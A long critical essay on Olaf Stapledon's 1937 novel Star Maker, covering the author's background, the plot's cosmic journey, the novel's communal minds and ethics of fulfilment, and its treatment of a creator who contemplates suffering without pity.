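# Olaf Stapledon's Star Maker: cosmic mind, value and the creator who does not pity

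## The book, its author and its story

Olaf Stapledon's *Star Maker* (1937) is a philosophical novel about the whole history of the cosmos. An unnamed Englishman leaves his body one night, joins his mind to the minds of beings on other worlds, and eventually becomes part of a single mind that spans the galaxies. That mind then meets its creator, the Star Maker, who looks at universes much as an artist looks at works. Bookshops shelve the novel as science fiction, a genre Stapledon hardly knew when he wrote it. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Stapledon, Olaf*, he was startled by the acclaim of science-fiction fans in the 1940s, and even more by the magazines they showed him.

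### Stapledon and his reasons for writing

William Olaf Stapledon (1886–1950) spent most of his life on the Wirral peninsula, near Liverpool. After Oxford he worked for a while, without enthusiasm, in the family shipping office in Port Said. In the First World War he drove an ambulance for the Quaker-funded Friends' Ambulance Unit and won the Croix de Guerre. He took a doctorate in philosophy at Liverpool in 1925 and turned the thesis into his first prose book, *A Modern Theory of Ethics* (1929), whose main ideas run through all his fiction.

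Stapledon turned to fiction because he hoped to reach more readers than he could with philosophy. According to SF Encyclopedia, his philosophy gave him another reason, because he thought human faculties were hopelessly inadequate for finding the truth. Each of his novels uses some device to get around them. In *Last and First Men* (1930), the device is a narrator from the far future who uses the brain of a present-day human to tell two billion years of history and the rise and fall of eighteen human species. The book caused something of a sensation, and Stapledon became a full-time writer.

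*Star Maker* came seven years later, a bad time for a book about galaxies because Italy had invaded Ethiopia and Spain was at war. Canavan (2016), in *A Dread Mystery, Compelling Adoration*, reports that the Ethiopian war disturbed Stapledon so much that he nearly abandoned the book. He was lecturing against fascism and British imperialism, and in favour of a world federation. His preface, dated March 1937, opens with the charge that such a book distracts from the defence of civilisation, and given his politics he must have put that charge to himself before answering it there.

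Stapledon answers that writers who shrug at the crisis deceive themselves. Some others do good work by writing propaganda or taking up arms, but he counts himself among those who are no use at either. He says that people in the thick of a struggle also tend to become partisan, even in a just cause, and that somebody has to keep up the "self-critical self-consciousness of the human species", the attempt to see human life in relation to everything else. Seeing the present crisis against a background of stars may, he suggests, make it matter more. By his own test, this wide view is "a mere sham and a snare" if it does not leave people determined to serve humanity.

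This is a decent defence of detachment in general but a weaker one of this book, because it doesn't show that thinking clearly about fascism requires imagining conscious nebulae. Stapledon seems to have been aware of this weakness. He calls his sketch childish in some ways and admits that it would make a very poor novel, then says that it "is no novel at all".

### The story

The narrator has gone out onto a hill above his suburb because he has "tasted bitterness". Canavan takes this to be the aftermath of a quarrel with his wife, but the text mentions no quarrel, only horror at the state of the world and at the couple's own futility. He can see the lit windows of the house he and his wife have shared for fifteen years. He thinks of their marriage as a tiny working example of true community, and wonders what it can mean in a universe this large. Then the ground disappears and he becomes a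 bodiless point of view, rushing away from the Earth.

The narrator searches thousands of stars for a planet and comes close to despair. Stapledon relied on a theory of his time that planets form only when stars pass close to one another, which would make planets extremely rare. At last the narrator reaches the Other Earth. Its people are recognisably human, but they use taste and smell for much of what we do by sight. They sort themselves into races by flavour and persecute those with the wrong flavour. Radio can feed pleasures directly into their brains, and enthusiasts are planning a life spent entirely in bed, receiving programmes.

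For a year or so, the natives whose minds the narrator enters take him for a demon, an angel or a symptom of madness. Then he meets Bvalltu, an elderly, unsuccessful philosopher, who invites him to stay. War breaks out, and rockets destroy city after city. In the ruins of his own capital, Bvalltu explains that his species has reached this level of civilization many times before and has always sunk back, in cycles of about twenty thousand years. This time it may not recover, because the planet is losing its air and the war has delayed the research that might have stopped the loss.

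The narrator is appalled. He could accept struggle and waste as the conditions in which minds grow, but not that a whole world's struggle should come to nothing. If there is a Star Maker, he thinks, it must be Hate. Bvalltu replies that he must praise the Star Maker even if it tortures those he loves, and that he would still praise if there were no Star Maker. The rest of the novel returns to this disagreement on larger and larger scales.

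The two leave together. At first they can project themselves only into worlds whose minds resemble their own, so every world they enter is going through some form of the crisis of the 1930s. Its people have the machinery for a world community but lack the character for one. From each world they recruit a companion, whose different mind lets the party reach stranger places, and the travellers gradually become a communal mind, a single consciousness whose members remain distinct persons. They visit a people descended from something like starfish, among whom the whole tribe fathers every child, and they meet intelligent flocks of birds and living ships. One race of plant-men sleeps rooted in the sun by day and works by night. It gives up its roots for industry, becomes wretched, and returns to them, but then grows so devoted to contemplation that nobody repairs the machinery that keeps water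 on the planet.

Most worlds fail, through war, bacteria, falling moons or some small flaw of temperament. A few reach lucidity, a clear and wide awareness of oneself, others and the whole, which Stapledon calls awakening. Awakened worlds build utopias in which nobody controls another's labour for private profit and almost nobody has to be forced to obey the law. The most advanced learn to detach planets from their orbits and send them between the stars, warmed by small artificial suns.

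Awakened worlds can still go mad. Some become obsessed with spreading their own form of community across the galaxy, and they do it by conquest. The saner worlds form a League and arm themselves, and the fighting damages even the winners. Canavan endorses the biographer Robert Crossley's reading of the episode as a parable of fascism and an ineffective League of Nations, which seems right. The rescue fits the parable less well, because it had no equivalent in the politics of 1937. The Symbiotics, an ancient partnership of a fish-like and a spider-like species, pacify the empires by telepathy. They have also been steering the narrator's journey all along, so that the explorers can report home.

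A galactic utopia follows, and then a war with the stars, which the inhabitants of the planets had taken aeons to recognise as alive and conscious. Before the stars there were living nebulae, the clouds from which the galaxies formed. Stapledon had devoted an early draft to them but put it aside, and it was published in 1976 as *Nebula Maker*. After the war comes a second utopia, and the galaxy acquires a mind. Much later, as the stars are dying, the awakened galaxies form the cosmical mind, of which the narrator is a part. In the supreme moment, a brief period near the end of cosmic history, this mind faces the Star Maker, and a blinding light strikes it down.

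The narrator then dreams that he watches the Star Maker learn his craft on one universe after another. An early one consists of music and has no space. Dainton, in *Life without Space*, compares it with the philosopher P. F. Strawson's thought experiment about a world of pure sound. In another universe, creatures who face a choice take every option at once, and each option begins a new history. Our own cosmos is one of the series, and by no means the best. The series ends with the ultimate cosmos, which is the most perfect, but some of its inhabitants still suffer terribly. The creator contemplates it without pity, and the narrator protests but still worships him.

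Canavan places the many universes before the meeting with the Star Maker and treats them as things the cosmical mind lives through. In the novel they come after the meeting, which matters because the narrator offers the series of creations only as his mind's attempt to interpret an encounter it could not take in.

The narrator wakes on the hill. The church clock had struck the first stroke of midnight as he left, and it now strikes the remaining eleven, so the entire journey took place between two strokes. He imagines Spain's burning cities, the young men saluting Hitler, the prison camps of the Russian Arctic and the colonies of Africa. Stapledon cut a good deal from the epilogue in revision, but Canavan, who has compared the drafts, overstates the change in saying that Stapledon replaced its specific politics with platitudes. The narrator decides that it is more urgent, not less, to take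 some part in the coming struggle.

### The scale of human history

SF Encyclopedia gives the span of the story as 100 billion years. If that were a calendar year, the two billion years of *Last and First Men* would take up about a week, and the five thousand years since the invention of writing less than two seconds. Stapledon roughly follows these proportions in how much space he gives to events. Rosenbaum points out in *Olaf Stapledon* that the entire action of the earlier novel takes up less than one paragraph here.

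Stapledon also drew charts for the back of the book, which are included in Digital Archive Ontario's scan of the 1937 edition of *Star Maker*. On the first, humanity appears, reaches industrialism and dies out on Neptune before anyone in the galaxy has travelled between the stars. The wars of the worlds, the utopias and the cosmical mind all come later. A second chart continues past the death of the last galaxy to "complete physical quiescence". Stapledon warns that he placed the events to suit his story, and that the cosmos may be much younger than he has made it.

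Stapledon offers a scale model of space in the first-edition text (Distributed Proofreaders Canada, 2020). If Wales stands for our galaxy, the nearest star is thirteen feet from the Sun, and the remotest galaxy visible to telescopes of the day is 60,000 miles away. He says the Earth is a grain one-twentieth of an inch across, but that must be a slip, because he has just made the Earth's whole orbit a thousandth of an inch wide. The right figure is nearer one twenty-millionth of an inch.

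Stapledon does not mean any of this to make people feel worthless. "A living man is worth more than a lifeless galaxy," he writes in the same note. Size matters to him only because a large and long-lived cosmos has room for more kinds of mind.

### A vision that may be true "in temper"

The narrator keeps warning that his story is unreliable, and the warnings grow stronger as the subject gets larger. He thinks he has described the Other Earth about as well as historians describe the human past. His accounts of the stranger worlds, taken literally, must be "almost wholly false", and he can only hope they have the kind of truth people sometimes find in myths. He has kept a few shreds of the supreme moment, and those are symbolic. He calls the series of creations "my dream, my myth". Back on the hill, he concedes that the vision may be wrong even in its overall form, and claims only that "in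 temper perhaps it was even true".

It is not obvious what it would mean for a temper to be true. Stapledon began to answer this in the preface to *Last and First Men*, where, as Canavan quotes him, a "true myth" expresses the highest admirations possible within a culture. By that definition, a myth's truth depends on what people can admire and hardly at all on the facts of astronomy or theology. In the preface to *Star Maker* he goes further, saying that the spiritual life is the search for the attitude that is "in fact appropriate" to our experience as a whole, as admiration is appropriate towards a fine human being. On this view an attitude can be right or mistaken, so a vision could get every detail of the cosmos wrong and still teach someone the right way to face it.

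The argument that this vision does so is weak. The narrator says that reality itself "surely" impelled him to imagine it, but anyone who has had a vivid dream could say the same. He also doesn't treat the vision as evidence that a creator exists. Midway through the journey, the explorers have no intellectual doubt that the cosmos is self-sufficient and had no maker, but they still feel a presence behind it. It is safest to read the book as a full-length account of an attitude, which readers can test against their own experience.

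Stapledon described the novel as the confession of faith of "a pious agnostic". His piety was loyalty to what he called the spirit, meaning the striving of conscious life towards lucidity, community and creative action, though he did not believe that anything guarantees its success. The narrator shows the same mix of loyalty and doubt in the first pages, before the journey starts. He asks whether his marriage proves that people are at heart loving, that love is basic to the cosmos, or that he and his wife will live for ever, and answers that it proves none of these things and guarantees only "its own imperfect rightness". He looks past the stars and finds no Star Maker and no Love, but notices that he feels like worshipping anyway.

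This position is hard to refute by pointing to the bleak plot, because loyalty to the spirit never rested on the promise of a way out. Canavan concludes that the book is depressive at bottom because each larger system in it also runs down and Stapledon never finds an escape. This is accurate about the plot but does not undermine that loyalty. Stapledon has a harder time explaining why someone loyal to the spirit should also praise a universe that crushes it. Bvalltu offers that praise in his speech in the ruins but gives little reason for it.

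### Reception

The first print run sold about 5,000 copies. Bertrand Russell and the novelist L. P. Hartley reviewed the book admiringly, and Virginia Woolf wrote to Stapledon to praise it. H. G. Wells, a longtime correspondent of Stapledon's, was cooler about its ambition. In a letter to him of June 1937, which Canavan quotes, Wells wrote that he "gave up trying to swallow the Whole years ago". In the *Left Review*, Simon Blumenfeld made the complaint that Stapledon had tried to answer in advance in his preface, calling him one of the "utopia-mongers" with no interest in the problems of the day. In a prologue for a 1965 edition, the Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges called *Star Maker* "a prodigious novel".

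## Minds that merge, and what the novel holds to be good

A communal mind forms when telepathy links many individuals so closely that each has the others' memories and perceptions as his own, and all attend and think as one consciousness. The members keep their own temperaments and can still see one another as separate people.

Two species in the novel nearly meet this definition of a communal mind, which requires both shared experience and members who are individuals in their own right. In one, flocks of birds no bigger than sparrows think by radio, and each flock has one mind. A bird that strays from its flock has only reflexes, so the flock is one person with a scattered body. The plant-men are individuals who feel united by day with the source of all being, but none of them gains the thoughts or perceptions of another.

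Stapledon has a philosophical reader ask whether the members become one stream of experience or remain many streams that are exactly alike. The narrator replies that he doesn't know and suspects the question is meaningless. He alternates between "I" and "we", and explains that he and his companions were distinct for love but identical for knowledge, wisdom and worship. This is less self-contradictory than he fears, since two people could share every memory and still differ in temper and in what they would do next.

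### From a marriage to the cosmos

The smallest community in the novel is the narrator's marriage. He and his wife have grown together like two trees, "mutually distorting, but mutually supporting", into what he calls one larger and more conscious life. They share a home, children and daily talk, but without telepathy their thoughts stay private, and he can find her infuriating. He uses the marriage as his touchstone for understanding every society he visits.

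The narrator shares sensations and most thoughts with Bvalltu from the start, though Bvalltu can keep a thought back by an effort of will. Bvalltu can't do this while asleep, and at first he resents having his dreams watched. The narrator is bored by his host's passion for works of art made of tastes. In time they pool their memories so thoroughly that they often forget which of them is which, and now and then a third mind wakes in them that is more lucid than either. One serious quarrel over their plans drives both temporarily mad, because a conflict inside a shared mind works like a split within one person.

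Each explorer in the band has the memories of all the others, and their common attention works through whichever member is best suited to the matter at hand. But each member's own former life stays especially vivid to him. He fought "as a private soldier" only in that life, so only those memories let the common mind feel what a single life is like from inside. As part of the band, the narrator sees his wife more coldly but also with more generous affection.

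A whole world can acquire a mind only when telepathy is far advanced, most people know far more than anyone on Earth does, and society is as closely knit as a nervous system. Its citizens share the world-mind's thoughts but still have lovers, quarrels and careers. They can also break the law, which is enforced only against dangerous lunatics. Ostracism is usually enough to stop other lawbreakers. The world-mind outlives its members and may plan millions of years ahead.

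Worlds can then join as people do. The Symbiotics fill a small outlying cluster of stars with natural and artificial worlds, and thousands of world-minds begin to wake as a single mind. They share their contemplation and telepathic study of other galaxies. Each world keeps its own kind of body and character. A world that newer ones have surpassed may live on in a backwater or choose to die and give up its material. The mind of the galaxy comes later and includes the stars, which turn out to be persons too.

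The cosmical mind, the last and highest level, unites only the few galaxies that have awakened. Hall (2023), in *Demiurge and Deity*, points out that this mind thinks itself "crippled" and must prepare for death while still in its adolescence. It therefore has hardly any time to use its immense understanding.

### Why the mad empires are not communities

Telepathic unity does not make a mind good, because the mad empires have it too. When they attack a backward world, every invader takes part in the single mind of his race. They have lost their close friendships, their creative work and the power to examine their own motives. They have stopped exploring other minds and cannot imagine that a simpler culture might suit its own people better. Stapledon compares appealing to their citizens with asking a maniac's brain cells to make a stand for gentleness.

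One peaceful people uses hypnosis to break up an invading group mind, hoping its members will recover as individuals. The members prove incapable of sane community and die out after ages of tribal quarrels. Unlike a true communal mind, the invading mind had not preserved them as persons.

The distinction is harder to apply than this suggests, and Stapledon partly admits it. The explorers are often "desperately at a loss to decide on which side sanity lay". He seems less aware of the difficulty in his account of one of the bird-cloud worlds, where a party that wants a world-mind fights a party of individualists. The individualists have been slaughtering their opponents, who therefore have some claim to self-defence. But the world-mind party wins by flooding the individualists with radio until their personalities crumble, and then rebuilds many of the birds into new, loyal flocks. The narrator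 finds this war astounding but does not condemn it, though the standard he applies to the mad empires should have left him appalled. The victors soon pass beyond the explorers' understanding, which in this novel is usually a sign of progress.

### The good as fulfilment

Stapledon had set out his standard of value in *A Modern Theory of Ethics*. In a passage that Hall quotes, he defines good as the "fulfilment or progressive fulfilling of the activities of teleologically active substances", that is, of anything whose activity is directed towards an end. On this view, it is good when such a being carries its activity through and bad when something thwarts it. The being need not be human, and its good isn't the same as its pleasure.

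Later in the same book Stapledon writes that the ideal is for the whole universe to "achieve organism" and fulfil its capacity on the highest level that emerges. Humanity's part is to organise its own small planet and help to develop a richer and more unified mind. This ideal doesn't quite follow from the definition, which makes fulfilment good for every active being but doesn't rank a galaxy's fulfilment above a beetle's. That ranking needs a further premise, either that the activities of larger minds are worth more or that smaller beings find their own fulfilment by taking part in larger ones.

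Stapledon relies on the second premise in the novel, and he argues for it best in the episode of the starfish people. Their main fault is surrender to the tribe, so their prophets tell them to be true to themselves, as ours tell us to love. The narrator thinks the two religions are almost the same at their best. "To love is to will the self-fulfilment of the beloved," he writes, and the lover grows by loving. Neither religion works very well. Humans who are told to love their neighbours as themselves come to see those neighbours as poor copies of themselves, and the starfish people, told to be themselves, conform to the tribe.

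This is why community has a place in the theory. Lucidity and diversity have places too. Lucidity is the fulfilment of a mind's activity of knowing. Diversity matters because a communal mind made of identical members would learn nothing from joining them, and because a species without it cannot adapt. On one planet, women choose to have their children by "brute-men", the admired type of dictator, until the race has bred out nearly all its sensitivity and originality. It survives in stupid barbarism for some millions of years before a small rat-like animal destroys it.

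Anderson (1975), in *Evolutionary Futurism in Stapledon's 'Star Maker'*, finds the same balance in *Philosophy and Living* (1939), where Stapledon calls it "personality-in-community" and rejects both extreme individualism and herd mentality. Anderson also compares the novel with the work of Alfred North Whitehead, the English philosopher who saw nature as processes related like the parts of an organism. In Whitehead's system, what perishes achieves "objective immortality" because later things incorporate it. His God has an eternal side and a side that the world affects, and Anderson sees both in the Star Maker.

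The debt to Whitehead is plausible, since Stapledon published a technical paper on him in 1929 and called Whitehead's system the most brilliant of the age in *Philosophy and Living*. But Anderson goes too far in concluding that nothing of value is lost in the novel's universe. The plant-men's insight survives their extinction and helps later worlds, but that is much less of a consolation to a plant-man dying of thirst than to someone who cares about the insight.

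### Whether more worlds would be better

After the mad empires fall, the more advanced worlds of the galaxy want ten thousand times as many worlds with minds as already exist. Others answer that scale does not matter to the spirit.

Stapledon's theory can support either side. If fulfilment is good wherever it occurs, a new world full of active beings adds to the good even when it closely resembles an old one. But if the aim is a single mind of the greatest possible lucidity, a new world is worth having only when it contributes something new, and eventually most would not. Stapledon's preference for variety over sheer size, in the note on magnitude, points to the second view. So does an earlier remark in the novel that the saner worlds often reach a point where more people and goods no longer help them use their finer capacities.

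The first side can still reply that nobody knows in advance which world will have the new idea. The utopias apply the same reasoning to their own citizens, letting many people spend their lives on "freakish and irresponsible self-expression" for the sake of the few who turn out to be original. By that argument, having ten thousand times as many worlds might be a sensible gamble, provided their inhabitants had good lives.

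### The murder that nobody prevented

The mad empires destroy three systems of worlds by making their suns explode. The victims are nobler than any race the explorers have met, and none of them thinks of resisting. They believe fighting back would permanently damage their communal spirit. They die praising the universe, believing that what they have achieved is "indestructibly woven into the tissue of the cosmos".

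The Symbiotics and their partner worlds notice the first murder and are still studying the situation when the second takes place. By then they know they can prevent another, but they calmly wait for the third.

The explorers are horrified. The doomed worlds are full of new lovers, scientists in the middle of their research and artists at work. The onlookers feel roughly what a spectator feels for a good tennis player who sprains an ankle in the first round. They wait because the loss is small on the scale of the cosmos and because one more attack will teach them more about the madness of the empires. They act only when a fourth system is preparing to die, using telepathy to reach and wake the sane core of individual imperialists.

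The victims' reason for not fighting does not excuse the onlookers. A long war would arguably have ruined what was best in these worlds, as Stapledon shows it doing to others, but the Symbiotics have a remedy that requires no war. The victims never ask for help, which somewhat favours the onlookers' case, though they too have learned to see their own deaths as a small matter.

The appeal to knowledge is the better of the two reasons. Waiting could be defended if it had been the only way to save the rest of the galaxy, just as a doctor might hold back a treatment that would fail if given too early. But the Symbiotics make the weaker claim that greater insight would be worth the sacrifice. The murder is a plain loss by the 1929 definition, because it cuts short the activities of whole populations. The onlookers can accept it only by treating those populations as material for something larger.

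### The living stars

The theory does better when the victim is a star. By the time of the galactic utopia, civilizations have been using stars on an enormous scale and have broken up many for the energy in their atoms. They then try to steer stars off their courses, along with their planets, to travel to other galaxies. Stars begin to erupt and burn up the worlds around them. The survivors at first take this for a series of accidents. Much later they learn that stars are alive, have a society of their own, and experience their motion through the galaxy as a dance that each chooses to perform perfectly. The civilizations had seen steering a star as engineering, but it violated what the star most wanted to do.

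A morality based on likeness to ourselves or on telepathic kinship would give little guidance on how to treat stars. If the good is the fulfilment of any being with ends of its own, it includes the fulfilment of stars, and the worlds were doing wrong before they knew that stars had minds. Their ignorance is a partial excuse, but they were the most lucid minds in the galaxy, and they overlooked the largest minds near them while using some of them as fuel. The stars were no more perceptive, since they took the inhabitants of planets for vermin.

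The two sides eventually form a partnership, from which the mind of the galaxy grows. The stars can keep their dance, and the worlds their own pursuits. Stapledon tells a smaller version of this story earlier, about the Symbiotics. Their two species nearly exterminated each other when one monopolised industry, and they recovered by finding work that suited each.

### Whether individuals count in themselves

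It is hard to say whether Stapledon values individuals for their own sake, because he so often values them for what they contribute as well. The strongest evidence that he does comes on the hill, before the journey begins, where the narrator says that even the whole cosmos could not convince him that his marriage, his "prized atom of community", was insignificant. The marriage matters there without contributing to anything else. The Symbiotics, too, define the goal of society as a world of awakened and sensitive personalities who understand one another. In the galactic utopia, some groups of worlds care more for personal relations than for any galactic project, and the narrator welcomes them as a guard against tyranny.

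Other passages treat people as contributors. The explorers' pity for the last survivors of dying worlds is "part of our schooling". The Symbiotics secretly help some backward worlds through their crises but preserve others that they judge incapable of advance, much as we keep wild animals in national parks. For aeons these peoples go through the troubles of modern Europe again and again while the Symbiotics study them. If they really can't advance, it may be impossible to help them reach a utopia, but the Symbiotics don't seem to consider relieving even some of their misery, which would still be possible.

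Stapledon generally treats persons as valuable in themselves, but when their interests conflict with those of a higher mind, he usually sides with the higher mind. The narrator and his fellow explorers are horrified at first, but they come to share the victims' calm and see their horror as a limitation. A reader may reasonably think their first reaction was right.

### The two lights

The same disagreement affects the question of whether the cosmic view shrinks human concerns. Early in the journey the narrator wonders if mankind matters more to the universe than "rats in a cathedral". Back on the hill, he names two lights for guidance, the "little glowing atom of community" in the window of his home and the cold light of the stars, which stands for a reality beyond the cosmos. In the second light, he says, the human crisis "does not lose but gains significance", and taking part in it seems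 more urgent.

The narrator calls this strange and does not argue for it. His journey gives him some support, because he has found the crisis of the 1930s on thousands of worlds and learned how few survive it, so he now knows what a species may lose by failing. But someone else could conclude from the same facts that one more failure among thousands of worlds is a small thing, which is how the Symbiotics reasoned about the third murder. With the cold light alone, the narrator could have watched with interest as Europe burned, and he needs the lamp in the window to give him a reason to act.

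Canavan doubts that the two lights are enough. He reads the novel as blocking hope for humanity's political future and taking away the comforts of religion. He finds the final call to action muted, closer to clinical depression than to courage. Canavan also found that the last page of Stapledon's early notes for a book about the future was headed "How [to] face it all?" with nothing below.

The novel supports the political half of this reading more than the hopeful critics allow. On one insect-like world, peaceful races destroy their weapons in front of their prisoners, endure invasion and mass torture without fighting back, and finally convert the invaders. The narrator reflects sadly that this could not happen on Earth, because our capacity for community is "still too weak".

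An essay in The Nation, *Olaf Stapledon’s Cosmology of Peace*, takes the opposite view and treats the novel as a vision of how a civilization might get past fascism. It stresses that the advanced worlds harmonise individual minds without absorbing them. This is true of the band of explorers and the best utopias, but not of the conquered bird-clouds. The essay concedes that Stapledon offers no plan for getting past fascism. In the few worlds that come through the crisis, people wake almost suddenly to a new sanity. Stapledon calls the change a miracle, meaning that nobody could have predicted it from what was known of their nature.

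Simon Blumenfeld's 1937 attack has some force here, although his charge that Stapledon took no interest in the problems of the day is unfair. The novel is full of the period's politics. The living ships, for example, are born into castes of masters and workers depending on which side of the mother they come from. When scientists show that upbringing makes all the difference, a workers' dictatorship goes to war with a corporate state that promises harmony between its "port and starboard flanks", and the war destroys what was humane in both. A socialist reader could recognise all this and still complain that the novel gave him nothing to do. The lucky worlds reach utopia through a change of heart, and Stapledon can describe that change but can't explain how to bring it about.

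Contrary to Canavan's view, that complaint doesn't make the book hopeless. The change is unpredictable but possible, and the narrator has seen it happen to peoples no better than his own. He knows that humanity and every utopia he has visited will end, but he can't tell from this whether Europe can avoid the war he sees coming. He has decided to help before he knows.

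## The creator as artist, and the problem of suffering

For most of the journey, the narrator hopes that something behind the universe cares how its struggles turn out. In the thirteenth chapter, the cosmical mind seems to learn whether anything does.

### The meeting

At the supreme moment, the cosmical mind can sense only the insides of the dead stars where its last populations live. It perceives the Star Maker inwardly and pictures this perception as a point of light, brighter than all suns together, at the centre of a four-dimensional sphere whose surface is our three-dimensional cosmos. The mind flies up towards the light, carrying the longing of every world that ever worshipped anything. It thinks of itself as "the Church Cosmical, fit at last to be the bride of God", and expects its maker to stoop and embrace it, but the light blinds it and strikes it down.

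The Star Maker's mood hurts the cosmic mind more than the light does. He views the cosmos with "the aloof though passionate attention of an artist judging his finished work". He is pleased with what he has achieved, but he sees flaws in its conception, which he can no longer mend, and already wants to make something else. He absorbs what little excellence the cosmos has achieved and dismisses the rest.

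The cosmical mind cries out that the creature is nobler than the creator, because the creature loves and the creator neither loves nor needs love. Almost at once it is ashamed and takes this back. It reasons that a creator who loved his creature would be loving only a part of himself, but a creature who praises its creator praises something infinitely greater than itself. It concludes that a creature's virtue is to love and worship, while a creator's is to create and to be a goal that his worshippers can never reach. The mind decides that it is more than enough to have been "the rough sketch for some perfected creation", and looks ahead to its senility and death with quiet interest.

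### A maker who learns

The Star Maker has two aspects. In one he is eternal and perfect, and sees all times at once. In the other he starts as an infant and makes universes one after another, in a time of his own. The narrator admits that no human mind can conceive how one being could be both, and the history of creation that follows is the narrator's myth.

The infant maker can create any law of nature he likes, but he cannot make twice two equal five. His immaturity and his material also limit him. He draws the substance of each universe from his unconscious depths, which are the eternal spirit itself, so it has tendencies of its own. These often defeat his plans and lead him to better ones.

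The Star Maker's first cosmos is a rhythm of sound and silence, a drumbeat that he develops into a more complex pattern. Contemplating it makes him want to create something subtler. In a later, musical cosmos, some of the themes begin to behave in ways he has not prescribed. He watches with great interest, and they give him ideas that they are too simple to carry out. He finishes this cosmos by joining its last moment to its first, so that its time is circular.

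In the next cosmos, the Star Maker gives minds and wills to some of the patterns, intending them to produce a harmony. Instead, each tries to reshape the whole cosmos in its own form. They fight, injure one another and feel pain, which he has never experienced or imagined. He had not planned this, but he watches with "almost diabolical glee" until they have reduced their cosmos to chaos.

The Star Maker finds that part of him enjoys seeing his plans go wrong. Eventually he splits himself into two spirits, one that seeks life and awareness and one that mocks and destroys, and sets them to compete for the souls of his creatures. At death the creatures pass into a timeless heaven or a timeless hell. Most are dim and weak, so hell soon fills up while heaven stays almost empty. The good spirit pities them and enters their world to redeem them by his own suffering. Heaven is then populated, though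 plenty of creatures still go to hell. Smith (2018), in *Knowledge and Cosmos*, reads this as a critique of Christianity, which it plainly is. The narrator asks how a maker could condemn creatures to agony for a weakness he gave them himself.

In another cosmos the two spirits compete over evolution. The evil one lets useful adaptations keep developing until they become fatal, as when teeth grow too large to eat with or intelligence turns into a mania for power.

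Our cosmos is the Star Maker's first mature work. He treats his material with more respect than before, and he sketches the spiritual climax first, then fits the physics and biology to it. He comes to revere the result as more real than himself, learns from it and outgrows it. After many more universes he makes the ultimate cosmos, which draws together the essence of all the others, as the last movement of a symphony may draw together the earlier ones. Our cosmos compares to it roughly as a single atom compares to a human being. The joy that this ultimate cosmos and its maker find in each other gives rise to the eternal spirit, which has also existed all along.

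Crossley, whom Canavan quotes, calls the Star Maker "a failed artist, eternally discontent with his work". This describes most of the series of creations well, but not its end, where the maker finds "the fulfilment of desire".

### Whether he is indifferent

At his angriest, the narrator calls the Star Maker "the indifferent, the ruthless, the invincible tyrant". "Ruthless" is a fair description, but "indifferent" is not, because the eternal spirit lives through every life "with complete understanding, with insight and full sympathy, even with passion".

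Cruelty is a different fault, because a cruel being cares about suffering and enjoys it. The infant Star Maker enjoys it, and he doesn't entirely outgrow this, since even the eternal spirit takes "cruel delight in the contemplation of every horror". But as the maker of our own cosmos, he loves his creatures "without pity" and has no wish to rescue them.

In the eternal spirit, the narrator says, "Love was not absolute; contemplation was." The spirit has all these feelings at once, including real pity, but none of them determines what it does, so its pity does not lead it to help.

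For the sufferer this may be worse than indifference, which at least involves no pleasure in the suffering. Canavan compares the Star Maker to the gods in *King Lear*, who kill us for sport as boys kill flies. The comparison fits the glee, but the Star Maker, unlike the boys, knows exactly what the victims experience.

Anderson cites Whitehead as a precedent, saying that he too denied that love is the ultimate value and criticised Christianity for stressing it. This seems to misread Whitehead. The passage Anderson quotes, about "the tender elements in the world", comes from *Process and Reality*, where Whitehead prefers that tenderness to the picture of God as an emperor or a ruthless moralist. In the same book, Whitehead calls God "the fellow-sufferer who understands". The Star Maker understands everything, but a "frosty ecstasy" masters any suffering he shares with us.

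### The defence and its difficulties

Stapledon never sets out a formal defence of the creator, but three claims scattered through these chapters add up to one.

The most important point the cosmical mind makes when it withdraws its protest is that virtue in a creator differs from virtue in a creature. The example of artists makes this plausible. Nobody blames Shakespeare for what happens to Lear, and a Shakespeare who kept rescuing his characters would have written worse plays. Hall explains the Star Maker in the same way, as a tragedian who wants the beauty of the whole. But the people in the Star Maker's works can feel, unlike Lear. The quality of the storm scene would not excuse a playwright who had to torture a real old man to get it right.

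The cosmical mind also argues that a creator's love for his creatures would only be love for a part of himself, but this argument is no better. His creatures surprise, frustrate and teach him, so they are separate enough for him to love. Even if they are parts of him, they feel their own pain.

The claim does have one good consequence, which the awakened worlds seem to miss. If the virtue of a creature is to love, no creature is entitled to the Star Maker's detachment. The Symbiotics acted like creators when they waited for the third murder, so by the cosmical mind's own standard the explorers were right to be horrified.

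Stapledon gives another reason when the Star Maker is finishing our cosmos. The special virtue of its creatures lies in being limited, particular and half awake, and "to save them from these would be to annihilate them". This argument has some force, since a person with unlimited knowledge, strength and time would hardly be the same person, and much of what the narrator loves in his marriage depends on both partners' limits.

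Pity seldom requires that much, though. Bvalltu's people needed air, and they would have been just as finite and muddled if their planet had kept its atmosphere. The people of the utopias are finite too, and nobody starves or bombs them. The narrator also reports that many later universes reached their goal with far less suffering, and without "the huge dead loss of utterly wasted, ineffective lives" that he finds in ours. The Star Maker could answer that those universes hold other creatures, and that we could have existed only in this one. That might explain why he didn't make a gentler universe in place of ours, but not why he let the air leak away from people who already existed, when he sometimes intervenes in other universes.

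The remaining claim, that every agony adds to the lucidity of the whole and so no tragedy is in vain, applies only to the ultimate cosmos. Our own cosmos, by the narrator's account, contains those utterly wasted lives, so the book's readers can take no comfort from the claim.

Even in the ultimate cosmos, those who suffer may not be the ones who gain lucidity. In earlier tragedies, Stapledon softened this problem by letting the victims see what their lives had been for. The murdered worlds, for example, die praising the universe. Here, a few of the ultimate beings are denied that consolation and "not only suffered, but suffered in darkness". They have full power of insight, but the Star Maker withholds the vision that would let them praise. The narrator is willing to suppose that they are only a few dark threads in a golden tapestry and that everyone else is in bliss, but he still says that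 such desolation "ought not, ought never to be".

This is the best moral passage in the novel, and no amount of happiness elsewhere would answer it. It is also uncomfortable, because the narrator remembers that as the cosmical mind he calmly watched the sorrows of his own "little members" and thought them a small sacrifice for his lucidity. He can't be calm now because these sufferers are his equals, but he doesn't consider that his earlier calm may have looked to those members much as the Star Maker's looks to him.

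The defence depends almost entirely on a creator's virtue being different from a creature's, because the appeals to finitude and to lucidity cover too few cases of suffering. If the difference is real, the Star Maker needs no other excuse. But it would excuse him equally well whatever he did, even if he filled the ultimate cosmos with nothing but sufferers in darkness.

### Agreement or submission

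Nobody answers the narrator's revolt. He turns his back on the Star Maker's perfection and longs to stand with his own "half animal kind" against both the powers of darkness and this tyrant. He tries to shut himself inside his separate self, but an irresistible light crushes its walls inwards. He feels anguish and horror, then writes, "And yet I worshipped!" He gives no reason for this surrender, though he had one for withdrawing his first protest.

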